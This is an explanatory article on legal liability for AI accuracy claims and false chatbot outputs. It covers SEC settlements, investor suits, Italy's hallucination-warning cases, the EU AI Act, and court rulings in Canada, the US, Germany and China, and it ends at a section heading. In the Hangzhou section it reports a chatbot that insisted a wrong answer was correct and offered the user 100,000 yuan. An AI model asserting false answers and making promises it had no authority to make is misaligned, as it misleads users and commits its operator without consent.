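In March 2024 the SEC settled with two investment advisers. Delphia paid $225,000 for saying that it used its clients' data in an AI system that picked investments, when it had no such system. Global Predictions paid $175,000 for falsely calling itself the "first regulated AI financial advisor". The SEC did not need to measure the accuracy of either firm's forecasts.

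The Presto Automation case was more closely related to accuracy. Presto sold voice software that took orders at drive-through restaurants, and it had said the software removed the need for people to do so. The SEC found in January 2025 that people had to step in on the vast majority of orders, but it imposed no fine. A restaurant that counted wrong orders might not have noticed a problem, because human corrections could hide the software's errors. Since Presto was selling a way to save labor, investors needed to know what share of orders the software completed alone.

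In April 2025 the SEC and federal prosecutors charged Albert Saniger, founder of the shopping app Nate, with defrauding investors who had put in more than $42 million. According to prosecutors, Saniger claimed that AI completed more than 90 percent of purchases, when the true share was effectively zero and contract workers in the Philippines completed them by hand.

#### What investors must prove

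Investors who sue for fraud must prove more than the SEC does. They must show that the company made a false or misleading statement of material fact, that it did so knowingly or recklessly, and that they lost money when the truth came out. When shares trade on a large public market, courts usually presume that investors relied on the statement, because the price reflects public information. If a false claim raised a share price from $42 to $50 and the price fell back to $42 when the company corrected the claim, an investor who had bought at $50 and still held the share could claim $8.

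Many of these suits fail because investors must show that the company knew its claim was false or was reckless about whether it was true. Recklessness here means an extreme departure from ordinary care, such as ignoring an obvious warning. Under a 1995 law, investors must allege facts that strongly suggest this state of mind, generally before they can demand the company's internal documents. An executive might, for example, tell investors that a model is 97 percent accurate because an engineer said so. If the true figure is 75 percent, the FTC could act even though the executive was sincere, but investors would probably lose. Their case would be much stronger if the executive had received a report showing the 75 percent figure two weeks before making the claim.

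The same law protects forward-looking statements, meaning predictions and plans, in most private suits. A company isn't liable for a prediction if it labels the statement as a prediction and adds meaningful warnings about what could go wrong, or if investors can't prove that the company knew the prediction was false. This protection can cover "Our next model will make half as many errors" but not "Our current model makes half as many errors", because the second statement describes the present.

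Companies argue that praise such as "industry-leading AI" is puffery, which no sensible investor would rely on. In 2023 a federal judge in Ohio let investors continue part of their case against Upstart, an online lender, over its claims about how its AI model responded to changes in the economy. The judge dismissed claims based on some vaguer statements. A numerical claim is much harder to defend as puffery, but investors still have to show that the company knew the number was wrong or was reckless about whether it was right.

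#### Investor class actions over AI

Cornerstone Research, a consulting firm that tracks securities class actions, counted 15 AI-related suits in 2024 and 12 in the first half of 2025. Some of these suits concern other AI-related issues, such as business forecasts, so the number about what a product can do is smaller.

In a June 2025 suit, the shareholder Eric Tucker alleged that Apple's statements about the new version of Siri had hurt its share price, MacTech reported. The iPhone buyers' settlement doesn't compensate shareholders. The result of Tucker's suit may depend on how much of the new Siri existed when Apple previewed it in June 2024. If Apple had a working version and misjudged how long it would take to finish, its release date looks like an ordinary prediction. If it had nothing close to a working version, investors can argue that the preview misrepresented the state of the product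 at the time.

Courts dismiss nearly half of all securities class actions, most of the rest settle, and hardly any reach trial. These suits are also slow. In a case unrelated to AI accuracy, investors sued Doximity in April 2024 over its user counts and engagement rates. The court did not approve the $31 million settlement, which Doximity's insurers paid, until June 2026. Many of the AI suits filed in 2025 are therefore unlikely to produce a final result before 2027.

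### What each route can recover

| Who sues | Harm to prove | Defense that often decides the case | Possible result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customers | Money lost, often a price premium | Arbitration clause, or buyers saw different claims | Damages or partial refunds, sometimes an injunction |
| Competitors | Lost sales or reputation, or likely harm | No proof that the claim caused the loss | Injunction, lost profits, sometimes the advertiser's profits |
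| Investors | Loss when the truth lowered the share price | No knowledge or recklessness, or a protected prediction | Damages, usually through a settlement |
| SEC | None | Statement was true or immaterial | Fines, return of gains, bans on future violations |

An injunction won by a competitor can help future buyers the most because it can stop the advertisement, but earlier buyers get no money from it. Investors and customers in a class action can recover large sums, but the outcomes of their lawsuits do not necessarily show how accurate the product is.

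Many subscribers to AI services can't sue as a class because their contracts require arbitration, in which a private decision-maker replaces the court, and forbid customers from combining their claims. The Supreme Court upheld such clauses in *AT&T Mobility v. Concepcion* (2011). Two years later, in *American Express v. Italian Colors*, it enforced one even though proving a claim would have cost more than any single plaintiff could recover.

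If a false accuracy claim accounted for 5.5 percent of the price of a chatbot subscription, the share alleged in the Siri case, a subscriber paying $20 a month would overpay by $13.20 a year. A million subscribers would together lose $13.2 million, enough to pay for lawyers and a proper test of the claim, but nobody would commission a test to recover $13.20. Lawyers sometimes file thousands of individual arbitrations at once to put pressure on a company, but they must first persuade thousands of people to sign up over a loss of about $13 each.

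People who use a free chatbot paid no premium. If a wrong answer costs them money, they have a different kind of case, over the output itself. Competitors that make similar claims may also choose not to sue, since they can expect the rival to examine their advertising in return. The SEC and investors have no reason to act if the seller has raised no money from investors.

These gaps leave Workado's 98 percent claim largely beyond the reach of private lawsuits. Its customers paid $49 a month, too little for most of them to sue alone, and a competitor that advertised its own accuracy percentage might not have wanted a court to examine how sellers test their detectors. A writer who lost work because a client trusted the detector was not a customer, competitor or investor, so none of these lawsuits would have compensated them.

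## Rules that require companies to warn of errors

Most of the cases so far were about claims that companies had made. Italy's competition authority, the Autorità Garante della Concorrenza e del Mercato (AGCM), which also enforces consumer law, instead acted against the chatbot companies DeepSeek, Mistral and Nova AI on the grounds that they had not clearly told Italian users that a chatbot's answers can be false. The European Union's AI Act goes further for a limited group of products, whose makers will have to declare how accurate the products are.

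### Italy's cases against three chatbots

AGCM opened its first case, against the Chinese developer DeepSeek, in April 2025. The case did not involve an accuracy figure. DeepSeek's chatbot is free, and the company told AGCM that its only promotion in Italy was news on its official social media channels.

#### How silence can mislead

Italy's Consumer Code contains the national version of the EU rule on misleading omissions, so AGCM had to identify a decision that users might make differently if they knew about the errors. *Delibera n. 273/25/CONS* (2025), issued by the country's communications regulator, AGCOM, quotes AGCM's opening letter at length. AGCM reasoned that choosing DeepSeek over a competitor's chatbot is a commercial decision. A user who doesn't know that the chatbot's answers may be invented makes that decision believing they are fully reliable. The same belief can then affect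 what the user does about an illness, an investment or a legal dispute.

The rule applies even when the product is free. *AI hallucinations as a consumer protection issue*, an analysis of two of the cases by the law firm BDK Advokati, reports that AGCM cited several Italian court decisions that apply the Consumer Code to free products.

This reasoning is weakest in assuming that consumers hold a mistaken belief. The quoted letter cites no survey of what Italians think about chatbots, and the French developer Mistral later argued that everyone knows AI systems hallucinate. AGCM (2026), the decision on Mistral, records that argument but does not answer it. If Mistral is right, a missing warning changes few people's decisions. But people may know that chatbots make mistakes in general and still not suspect one in the confidently worded answer they are reading. A survey could have shown how common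 that is.

A warning about hallucinations can help people decide whether to ask a chatbot and when to check its answer. AGCM relied on that benefit when it accepted DeepSeek's commitments, and it seems a better argument than AGCM's point about competitors. DeepSeek told the authority that no developer has eliminated hallucinations, and if every chatbot carries the same warning, it can't help anyone choose between them.

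The FTC would probably find a case like this harder to bring, because it would have to trace the users' false belief to something DeepSeek said or did.

#### What DeepSeek agreed to change

DeepSeek already had notices, but they were in English even for people who wrote in Italian. Its terms of use said that outputs "may contain errors or omissions", but users had to scroll to the bottom of the homepage to find the link to them. The table shows the changes that AGCM (2025) accepted, with the Italian wording translated.

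| Place | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Below the chat box | "Generated by AI, for reference only" | "AI-generated content. Always check the accuracy of the answers, which may contain inaccuracies", with a link to the terms |
| Sign-up page | No warning about errors | The same warning, placed before the registration button |
| Answers on sensitive topics such as medicine, law and finance | "This response is AI generated, for reference only" | An extra notice asking the user to check the answer's accuracy |
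| Terms of use | English only | Full Italian translation, shown by default to users with Italian internet addresses |

AGCM preferred the new wording because it includes the word "always" and mentions inaccuracies explicitly. "For reference only" is much vaguer, since an encyclopedia is also for reference and people generally assume that it is right. The chat notices appear in Italian whenever someone types in Italian, so users don't have to change a setting.

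DeepSeek also promised to reduce the number of hallucinations. It said it would

- filter low-quality material out of its training data,
- train its models further with specialised question-and-answer pairs and reinforcement learning, a method that rewards better outputs,
- let the finished models consult current outside sources, giving priority to authoritative ones.

AGCM welcomed this promise but considered the notices sufficient without it. The decision contains no target or starting error rate, so DeepSeek could keep the promise with an improvement too small for users to notice, and AGCM would struggle to prove that the company had broken it.

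#### Mistral and Nova AI

Mistral said it had actively offered its chatbot, Le Chat, to Italians only since 29 May 2025, when a promotion with the telecoms company Iliad began. AGCM opened its case five days later. Mistral also cited a help page about hallucinations, a pop-up that led new users to its terms, and Le Chat's tendency to suggest checking an answer when necessary.

AGCM accepted a permanent notice in Italian, which users see before and after logging in. On the website it reads, in translation, "Le Chat can make mistakes. Check the answers." The app has less room, so its notice mentions only "possible errors in the answers" and omits the instruction to check them. Both versions link to the terms, in which Mistral advises against treating the output as the only source of truth or a substitute for professional advice. The notice appears in Italian if the user's browser or app is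 set to Italian, so someone who writes in Italian in a browser set to English may get a more useful notice from DeepSeek.

Nova AI, from the Turkish company Scaleup, gives users access to other companies' chatbots, including ChatGPT and Gemini. BDK Advokati reports that AGCM found no warning about hallucinations and thought customers couldn't tell what a paid subscription would add. Scaleup agreed to warn users and to explain that Nova AI is only a single interface to several chatbots and does not combine or process their answers, according to AGCM's *The Italian Competition Authority secures transparent information on “hallucination” risks* (2026). Without that explanation, a buyer could easily assume that a service with access to four models compares their answers and catches some of the mistakes.

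#### The penalty for breaking a commitment

AGCM closed all three cases without finding an infringement or imposing a fine, but the commitments are binding. DeepSeek had 90 days to carry out its measures, which have no end date. DeepSeek and Mistral had to report to AGCM within 120 days of receiving their decisions. A company that breaks its commitments faces a fine between €10,000 and €10 million, and AGCM can suspend its business for up to 30 days for repeated breaches. AGCM can reopen a case if the facts change or the company supplied misleading information.

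As with the FTC's settlements, no court has tested the reasoning in AGCM's DeepSeek decision. The advertising lawyers' network GALA notes that the decision does not directly bind other developers, although it shows them what AGCM considers an effective notice.

The two Italian regulators also disagree about which of them is responsible. AGCOM argues that DeepSeek works as an AI search engine and so falls under the EU's Digital Services Act, which AGCOM supervises in Italy. AGCM replied that search is optional in DeepSeek, and typed "Ciao, come stai?" ("Hi, how are you?") into both Google and DeepSeek to compare them. Google returned results about a song by Dalida, while DeepSeek answered that it was well. The test shows that DeepSeek does more than search, but not how the law should treat it when a user turns search on. AGCOM has reserved the right to act itself.

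### Declared accuracy under the AI Act

The AI Act requires much more information than the Italian notices provide, but only for systems it classifies as high-risk. Under Article 13, which the European Commission's *Article 13* reproduces as amended in July 2026, the provider (the company that develops the system or sells it under its own name) must supply instructions for use that include

- the level of accuracy that it has tested and that deployers can expect, with the metrics it used,
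- any known or foreseeable circumstances that could affect that accuracy,
- where appropriate, how the system performs for particular groups of people,
- where appropriate, relevant information about the training and test data,
- where applicable, information that helps deployers interpret the output.

This is fairly close to what a well-supported accuracy claim would state, though Article 13 doesn't expressly mention sample size or margin of error.

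The EU AI Act sets no general minimum for accuracy. Article 15 requires accuracy to be "appropriate", which depends on the system's purpose and the state of the art, according to the European Commission's *Recital 74*. The Act also doesn't specify how to measure accuracy, and the European Commission's *Article 15* only requires the Commission to encourage the development of benchmarks and measurement methods. Until those exist, two providers of similar software can declare accuracy figures that nobody can compare.

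#### Which systems are high-risk

The European Commission's *AI Act*, an overview of the law, lists high-risk uses of AI, including scoring exams, sorting job applications, assessing credit and identifying people remotely from their faces or other physical traits. It also lists AI that serves as a safety component in infrastructure or in products such as surgical robots.

Most chatbots aren't classified as high-risk because the category depends largely on what the provider intends the system to do. A general assistant can summarise a job application, but its developer doesn't market it for choosing employees. If a company sells a recruitment tool built on the same model, the tool will usually be high-risk, and the company will have to declare its accuracy.

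The same distinction could apply to AI-text detectors. One sold to marketers, as Workado's was, would not be high-risk. One sold to schools to catch cheating in exams probably would be, because the Act's high-risk category covers systems that detect prohibited behaviour by students during tests. Its provider would then have to declare both an accuracy figure and the kinds of writing on which the detector does worse.

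These instructions go to the deployer. A bank would learn how often its credit software is wrong, but an applicant rejected by the software might never see the figure. The Texas settlement with Pieces has the same gap.

#### Dates and missing standards

The accuracy duties were due to start for stand-alone high-risk systems in August 2026, but an amending regulation that took effect on 27 July postponed them to 2 December 2027, the National Law Review reports. For AI inside regulated products such as medical devices and machinery, they start on 2 August 2028.

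One reason for the delay is that the technical standards are late. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, the Commission requested them from Europe's standards bodies in May 2023. The bodies missed the April 2025 deadline and then a second one. They published the first standard, on quality management, in October 2026 and were still working on the others. The law presumes that a company following an official standard meets the corresponding requirement, so a standard on accuracy would give providers a clearer idea of what to test.

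### What chatbots have to disclose

Article 50 of the AI Act has applied to many chatbots since 2 August 2026. Providers must design systems that interact directly with people so that those people know they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious. The article also requires machine-readable marks on AI-generated content, notices about emotion recognition and certain biometric systems, and labels on deepfakes and some published text. Generators already on the market before August had until 2 December 2026 to add the machine-readable marks.

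None of these duties requires companies to warn that an answer may be wrong. BDK Advokati likewise concludes that the AI Act itself would not have required DeepSeek or Nova AI to tell users about hallucinations. However, the European Commission's non-binding *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) state that one purpose of telling people they are dealing with AI is to prevent overreliance, meaning acceptance of wrong outputs.

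Disclosing that AI generated a text warns users of errors only if they already know that AI makes mistakes. Someone who thinks computers are more reliable than people might trust an answer more after learning that it came from AI. DeepSeek's old notice made it clear to people who read English that AI had generated the text, but Italy's competition authority (AGCM) still considered it inadequate.

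The duty also does not cover some products that make serious errors. The European Commission lists automated transcription tools among those that do not interact directly with people. The provider of a clinic's transcription software would therefore not have to give the doctor any notice under this part of Article 50, even if the software added sentences nobody spoke.

#### Notices in American states

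New York Senate Bill S934, introduced in January 2025, is similar to the Italian approach. It would require operators of generative AI systems to display a conspicuous warning that outputs may be inaccurate. The bill will lapse if it has not become law by the end of 2026, when the two-year legislative session ends.

Several state laws already in force require companies to disclose that they use AI rather than warn of errors. Since January 2025, California health providers that use generative AI to write to patients about clinical matters have had to disclose this and explain how to reach a person. The duty doesn't apply if a licensed provider has reviewed the message. The notice doesn't have to mention errors, though lawmakers were presumably worried about them, since a review can correct a message but doesn't change the fact that AI wrote it.

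A New York law that took effect in November 2025 requires companies offering AI companions to remind users at least every three hours that they are not talking to a person. California's law on companion chatbots, in force since January 2026, requires similar notices and a warning that the products may not suit some minors. Neither law requires a general warning that the chatbot's answers may be false.

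A state that did require AI companies to warn that "outputs may be inaccurate" would have a fairly strong defense against a First Amendment challenge, because the warning is factual and companies already publish similar ones voluntarily.

### Warnings, metrics and bans compared

Lawmakers can require a general warning of errors, as AGCM in effect did. They can require companies to declare an accuracy metric, as the AI Act will for high-risk systems. They can also ban unsupported claims and leave companies free to make none, which is broadly the FTC's approach.

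| Rule | What the company must know | What the user sees | How an authority can check |
|---|---|---|---|
| General warning | That the product can be wrong | The same sentence with every answer | Open the product and read the notice |
| Declared metric | How often the product is wrong at its intended task, and what affects that rate | A figure, if the instructions reach the user | Examine the test records or repeat the test |
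| Ban on unsupported claims | The evidence for whatever it chooses to claim | A supported claim, or nothing | Compare the advertising with the evidence |

The rules affect different companies. A ban on unsupported claims would have had little effect on DeepSeek, which hardly advertised in Italy. A general warning would not have corrected Workado's claim of 98 percent accuracy. A duty to declare an accuracy metric would have required Workado to have its own test before it sold any subscriptions.

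The safest way for a company to comply with a ban on unsupported accuracy claims is to make no claims. Workado, for example, can comply with its order by never publishing an accuracy figure again. This would protect customers from false figures, but they would not know how accurate the product is. Requiring companies to declare an accuracy metric avoids this problem, though small developers may find the testing expensive.

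#### The case for general warnings

A general warning costs almost nothing because it requires no test set, graders or agreed definition of an error. Even a very small company can include one in a free product. Regulators can also check for the warning without technical staff. For example, an official in Rome can open DeepSeek, type a question in Italian and see whether the notice appears.

A requirement to warn of errors is quick to introduce. Italy's competition authority, AGCM, closed its DeepSeek case eight and a half months after opening it, and the company then had three months to act. By contrast, the AI Act became law in August 2024, but the first accuracy declarations under it are not due until more than three years later.

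A warning next to the chat box is visible while someone reads an answer, whereas instructions for use may go unread after the purchase. For general assistants, there may currently be no good alternative to such a warning. They have no single task to measure, and a developer required to declare "a metric" could pick a flattering one, such as the lower of the two error rates published for GPT-6 Astra.

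#### The case against them

The main objection to these rules is that the warning stays the same whatever the error rate. Claude Fable 5.1 and Gemini 4 Carbon differ widely in how often they give wrong answers on the AA-Omniscience benchmark, yet both developers could truthfully display "AI can make mistakes", and neither would have to improve its model to comply.

Following the advice literally would also remove much of the reason for using a chatbot. Suppose someone asks 20 questions a day, 2 of them about medicines, and the chatbot is wrong on 15 percent of the medicine questions and 1 percent of the others. If each check takes three minutes, checking everything takes an hour. Checking only the two medicine answers takes six minutes and covers more than 60 percent of the expected errors (0.30 of 0.48 a day). But to choose sensibly what to check, the user needs to know which kinds of question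 have higher error rates, and the general warning doesn't include that information.

DeepSeek's additional notice on medical, legal and financial answers is better in this respect because it singles out the answers most worth checking. DeepSeek chose those topics because mistakes in them can do serious harm. But the model might make more mistakes about local history or sports results, and users would have no way to tell.

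Warnings can also shift responsibility onto users. DeepSeek told users in its English terms that they alone would bear the consequences of relying on an output. A company that has displayed a prominent warning may cite it in court when someone is harmed, so a rule meant to protect consumers could make it harder for them to recover their losses. People may also stop noticing a permanent banner after the first few days, which researchers can test by experiment.

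A developer could make its warning more useful, without giving a single accuracy figure, by testing its assistant on perhaps ten common kinds of question and naming the two or three on which it did worst. The warning might read, "In our October tests, this assistant was wrong most often about drug doses and recent court decisions." An authority could check that sentence against the test records, and the developer would have to update it when the model changed. The rule would need to specify the kinds of question, because otherwise a developer could test only the ones its model handles well.

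## Who answers when an AI system says something false

When an AI system gives a false answer, the loss falls first on whoever acted on it or on the person or company it was about. Whether they can recover that loss from the deployer or the developer depends mostly on older law about careless statements, defamation and defective products. A company's own statements about reliability can matter under all of these, because courts ask what people could reasonably believe or expect. In principle, an accuracy claim makes it more reasonable to believe an answer and a warning makes it less so, but courts have differed widely on how much weight to give warnings.

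### Air Canada's chatbot

Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, and Moffatt went to Air Canada's website to book a flight from Vancouver to Toronto. The site's chatbot said that customers who had already travelled could claim a reduced bereavement fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The answer linked to a page that stated the opposite rule. The airline refused a refund, and Moffatt took the airline to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims. The tribunal allowed most of the claim in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (Rivers, 2024).

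Moffatt had no lawyer and named no legal theory. Rivers treated the complaint as negligent misrepresentation, which has five elements in Canadian law:

- Air Canada owed Moffatt a duty of care, because it was selling a service to a consumer.
- The statement was untrue. An airline representative had already admitted by email that the chatbot had used "misleading words".
- Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate.
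- Moffatt relied on the answer, and it was reasonable to do so, since a customer has no reason to think that one part of a company's website is less accurate than another.
- The reliance caused a loss. Moffatt would not have flown at the last minute at full fare.

Rivers awarded C$650.88, the difference between the fares Moffatt paid and the bereavement fares, and C$812.02 in all with interest and fees. (The itemised fares in the decision actually give a difference of C$670.88, because two of the additions are each out by $10.)

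The finding that Air Canada was careless has the weakest support. The airline gave the tribunal no information about what kind of chatbot it used, and Rivers inferred carelessness largely from the wrong answer and the airline's failure to explain it. If a wrong answer were always enough to prove carelessness, a company would be liable however careful it had been. An airline that could show it had tested the chatbot on several hundred fare questions and corrected the errors would have had a credible argument that it took reasonable care.

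#### The "separate entity" argument

Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. Rivers took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. He called this "a remarkable submission" and considered the chatbot simply part of the website. A chatbot can't own money or be sued, so under the airline's theory nobody would owe Moffatt anything. The comparison with employees doesn't help the airline either, because a company is generally responsible for what its staff tell customers in the course of their work.

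The airline also relied on its tariff, the contract terms that apply to its tickets, but never produced it. In an email discussion, the law professor Kelvin Low wondered whether the terms included an entire agreement clause, which limits the contract to its written terms, and whether such a clause would hold against a consumer. The case leaves both questions open. It also doesn't settle whether a warning about errors would have changed the outcome, because the decision mentions no such warning. The decision doesn't mention any advertising of the chatbot's accuracy either.

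#### How far the decision reaches

Commentators cite *Moffatt* far more often than its legal status would suggest. The tribunal's decisions bind no court, and an Air Canada employee argued the airline's side. Hedley (2024), in *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, called it a low-level decision with a rather superficial analysis. Business Law Today acknowledges that it is not a court decision but calls it a useful reminder that companies remain liable for their AI tools. Sookman (2024), in *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, sees it as an incremental step, since earlier law had dealt with liability for pre-programmed tools. That seems about right. The decision is persuasive because its result is hard to dispute, but a better-prepared airline could have made that result much harder to reach.

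### Walters v. OpenAI

A Georgia court dealt directly with warnings in May 2025, in a defamation suit that the radio host Mark Walters had brought against OpenAI. The journalist Frederick Riehl had asked ChatGPT to summarise a real lawsuit involving the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun rights group. ChatGPT instead described a nonexistent embezzlement case against Walters. The case was called *Gottlieb v. Walters*, according to Walters's filing, *Plaintiff's Brief in Opposition to Defendant's Motion for Summary Judgment*.

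Riehl had seen several warnings. OpenAI told the court that a line below the text box read "ChatGPT may produce inaccurate information about people, places, or facts", and that another notice appeared at login. The terms of use required users to verify the output before publishing it and to take "ultimate responsibility" for what they published.

The court ruled for OpenAI without a trial, on three independent grounds. Goldman's *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination* quotes the order at length.

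The court held that the output had no defamatory meaning, because a reasonable reader in Riehl's position would not have taken it as fact without checking. Riehl knew from experience that ChatGPT invented things. He also knew that the lawsuit was more recent than the model's information, and he established within 90 minutes that the accusation was false.

Walters also failed to prove fault. He offered no evidence of what a careful publisher in OpenAI's position would have done differently. He argued that it was negligent to release a system known to hallucinate, but the court replied that this would make OpenAI liable for every error, however careful it was. As a public figure, Walters had to meet the higher standard of "actual malice", which required showing that OpenAI knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was true. OpenAI's expert described the company's efforts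 to prevent errors and warn users as industry-leading, and Walters did not rebut this.

Finally, Walters could not recover damages. He conceded that he had suffered no actual loss, and he had not asked for a retraction, which Georgia law required before he could seek punitive damages.

#### What the warnings contributed

The warnings helped OpenAI both as a reason not to read the output as fact and as evidence of care. But the court didn't have to decide whether the warnings alone would have been enough. A landlord with no experience of chatbots might have asked about Walters as a prospective tenant, seen the same warnings, believed the answer and turned him away. Walters would then have lost a home, and the landlord would have lacked most of Riehl's reasons to disbelieve the output.

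Goldman observes that if the disclaimers suffice, bringing this kind of lawsuit is pointless. He also doubts the test of care, because OpenAI is so large that it more or less sets the industry standard a court would judge it by. Tedone (2026), in *What Walters v OpenAI tells us about AI hallucinations and defamation liability*, expects disclaimers to carry less weight as people come to trust AI more. She adds that a claimant like Walters would also struggle in England, because the law there requires serious harm to reputation and the only reader did not believe the statement.

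According to OpenAI, Walters had accepted ChatGPT's terms too, but a chatbot can make false statements about people who have never used it. Warning users not to believe an answer doesn't obtain the consent of the person it is about, and it protects that person only if readers heed the warning. A newspaper that printed "some of our stories may be false" on every page would not normally escape liability for a false accusation, and it is not obvious why a similar warning should protect an AI company.

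None of the passages Goldman quotes weighs the warnings against OpenAI's own praise of ChatGPT. The omission probably made no difference for a reader as sceptical as Riehl. It could matter a good deal for the landlord, because promotion of the product as a reliable source would help explain why he believed it.

### Later American cases

Wolf River Electric, a solar contractor in Minnesota, has some of the evidence that Walters lacked. It sued Google in March 2025 over search results that falsely described a lawsuit against it by the state's attorney general. According to PPC Land's *Minnesota solar company sues Google over false AI-generated claims*, customers told the company they had cancelled contracts after reading that it had settled such a case. If so, readers believed the output and acted on it, and the company can calculate its loss. Google would also find it harder to argue that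 no reasonable reader would have taken the statement as fact.

Google moved Wolf River's case to federal court, and in July 2025 Wolf River asked to have it sent back to state court, according to Lambert's *Defamation in the AI Age*. That dispute is about which court should hear the case. There is no reported ruling on whether Google is liable or what legal effect any warning had.

On 24 July 2026, Google also failed to end a defamation suit by the conservative activist Robby Starbuck, according to Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026). Such a decision allows a case to continue but does not establish that the statements were defamatory. It does show that AI companies cannot rely on *Walters* to end every such suit at the start.

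### Three German rulings

Courts in Hamburg and Munich have been much less receptive to the argument that users know AI makes mistakes. They were deciding whether to order a company to stop repeating a statement, which under German law doesn't require proof of fault or financial loss. A company can therefore lose an injunction case in Germany even if the plaintiff could not win damages on the same facts in Georgia.

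#### Grok and Campact

In August 2025 the X account of Grok, xAI's chatbot, posted that the campaign group Campact received a large share of its money from the German federal budget. Campact denied receiving any government money. The Hamburg Regional Court prohibited xAI from repeating the claim, with a fine of up to €250,000 for each violation (LG Hamburg, 2025). The court gave xAI a chance to respond, but the company submitted nothing to show that the claim was true.

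The court rejected the idea that users discount a post because AI wrote it, reasoning that users would give Grok's statements particular weight because Grok described them as based on facts. Of these cases, this is the clearest example of a reliability claim counting against a company, although the claim came from the chatbot and not from an advertisement. The court also held that xAI had adopted the statements as its own by presenting them on the account it operated. The court did not discuss any disclaimer, and its reasoning went untested because it issued a short preliminary order with nothing from xAI on the facts.

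#### Google's AI Overviews in Munich

The regional court in Munich gave much fuller reasons on 28 May 2026, in a case about Google's AI Overviews, the summaries that appear above ordinary search results (LG München I, 2026). When someone searched for a publishing house with the German word for "scam", which Google's autocomplete had suggested, the overview began with "yes" and described subscription traps and unexpected bills. It had confused the publisher with unrelated companies. The first source it cited was a law firm's article that did not mention the publisher.

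Google argued that it was only a search engine, so it had to act only after notice of an obvious violation. The court disagreed, because the overview had its own wording and structure and made connections that none of the linked pages made. Google was the only party able to influence the algorithm. The victims couldn't sue the owners of the linked pages, because those pages had never made the accusation. The court was willing to consider that Google might have to check an overview only after a complaint, but the publisher had complained and Google still hadn't compared the text with its sources.

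Google's lawyers also argued that users could follow the links and knew not to trust AI blindly. The court accepted that this might be true, but held that a publisher remains liable for a statement even if readers could find out elsewhere that it is false. German courts already apply this rule to newspaper front pages, which many people read without turning to the article inside. The overview was a complete statement and contained no hint that it might be unreliable. The court added that if people had to check every link, the feature would be much less useful than Google said.

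That last point comes close to weighing the company's marketing against its warning. A company can't easily promote a summary as a way to avoid reading the sources and then defend it by saying that everyone reads them. A conspicuous notice inside the overview would have removed one of the court's reasons, but it would not have changed the rule that a chance to check does not excuse a false statement.

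In *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?*, Vetrugno (2026) considers the falsehood ordinary but the court's theory of liability highly unusual. Google has announced an appeal (Connor, Deutsche Welle), so the ruling is not final. A Google spokesperson said the company invests heavily to ensure that "the vast majority" of overviews are accurate. This is itself an accuracy claim, and it gives readers another reason to rely on the overviews.

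#### Perfume copies in Berlin

Four days later, LG Berlin II (2026) reached a different result about the same kind of overview. A perfume company complained that the AI listed cheap imitations of its scents by brand name. The court found no trade mark infringement because, in its view, the search company did not control the text's content and did not appear to be using the brands in its own commercial communication.

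The two courts applied different laws. The Berlin court had to decide under trade mark law whether a company was using a brand to promote its own business, while the Munich court had to decide who had made an accusation. According to the law firm SKW Schwarz, the rulings share the principle that a provider loses the protection of a neutral intermediary if people understand the output as the provider's own statement. But the courts also seem to disagree about a fact. The Munich court said that only Google could influence the algorithm behind the overview, whereas the Berlin court said that the operator merely provided the technical conditions for showing other people's content. A higher court will probably have to settle which description is right.

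### The promise in Hangzhou

In a Chinese case, a user asked a general-purpose chatbot about university admissions and received wrong information about a campus. When he objected, the chatbot insisted that it was right, offered him 100,000 yuan (about US$14,000) if it was wrong, and suggested that he sue at the Hangzhou Internet Court. It admitted the mistake only after he produced official documents, according to City News Service's *AI chatbot promised user US$14,000, court says it doesn't have to pay*. He then sued there for 9,999 yuan.

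The court dismissed the claim in a ruling it publicised in December 2025. The judgment is not public, but CTILS's *Chinese AI Service Provider Found Not Liable for Generating AI "Hallucinations"* (2026) is a detailed account by two lawyers. The promise did not bind the company because an AI system has no legal capacity to make one, the company had not used the chatbot to communicate such an offer, and a user could not reasonably rely on the promise.

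The court then classified the chatbot as a service, not a product, so the user had to prove that the company was at fault. It identified three duties for providers. They must strictly review illegal or harmful content. They must prominently tell users that answers may be wrong, with specific warnings on questions that affect people's safety or property. They must also use the industry's standard measures against errors, and stronger ones in fields such as healthcare. The company had put notices on the welcome page, in the user agreement and in the chat interface, and it had evidence of its technical safeguards. The user had also shown no actual loss.

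The warning therefore met one duty, but the others still applied. If the user had suffered harm, a company with perfect notices and no safeguards would presumably have lost on the third duty. Liang, in *Hangzhou AI hallucination case*, describes the Chinese approach as strict on illegal content and transparency but pragmatic on accuracy. In CTILS's account, the court did not weigh the notices against any advertising.

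The result can be reconciled with *Moffatt*, although both chatbots told a user that the company would pay money. Air Canada's chatbot was explaining the airline's refund policy, which customers expect an airline's website to describe correctly. The Chinese chatbot made an extravagant offer during an argument about a campus. Few people would think a company had authorised that offer, and the user had not spent anything because of it.

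### What developers and deployers agree between themselves

Air Canada could not have avoided Moffatt's claim by blaming a software supplier, if it had one. A contract between a developer and a deployer decides which of them ultimately pays, but it does not bind the customer, who can still sue the deployer.

Contracts between developers and deployers often contain the same "as is" clauses and liability caps that sellers use against customers. Many add an indemnity, which obliges one side to cover claims that outsiders bring against the other. The developer may also require the deployer to have a person review certain outputs or to tell customers they are dealing with AI.

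Suppose a deployer pays $1,000 a month for a chatbot that gives 400 customers a wrong rule, costing each of them $150. The customers' claims come to $60,000. If the contract caps the developer's liability at a year's fees, the deployer can recover at most $12,000, and only if it proves that the developer broke a promise. A salesperson's assurance that the chatbot is "extremely accurate" may not count as a promise if the contract has an entire agreement clause.

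A careful deployer would write the accuracy claim into the contract. The contract could require the chatbot to answer correctly at least 98 percent of an agreed set of 1,000 questions about the deployer's policies, with a new test whenever the model changes. If the developer refuses, that is some evidence that its accuracy claim is unreliable. The contract should also cover errors that the deployer causes, for instance by uploading last year's refund rules. A small deployer may be unable to negotiate these terms with a large developer, and will then carry most of the risk of statements it can't fully control.

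### Professionals have to check

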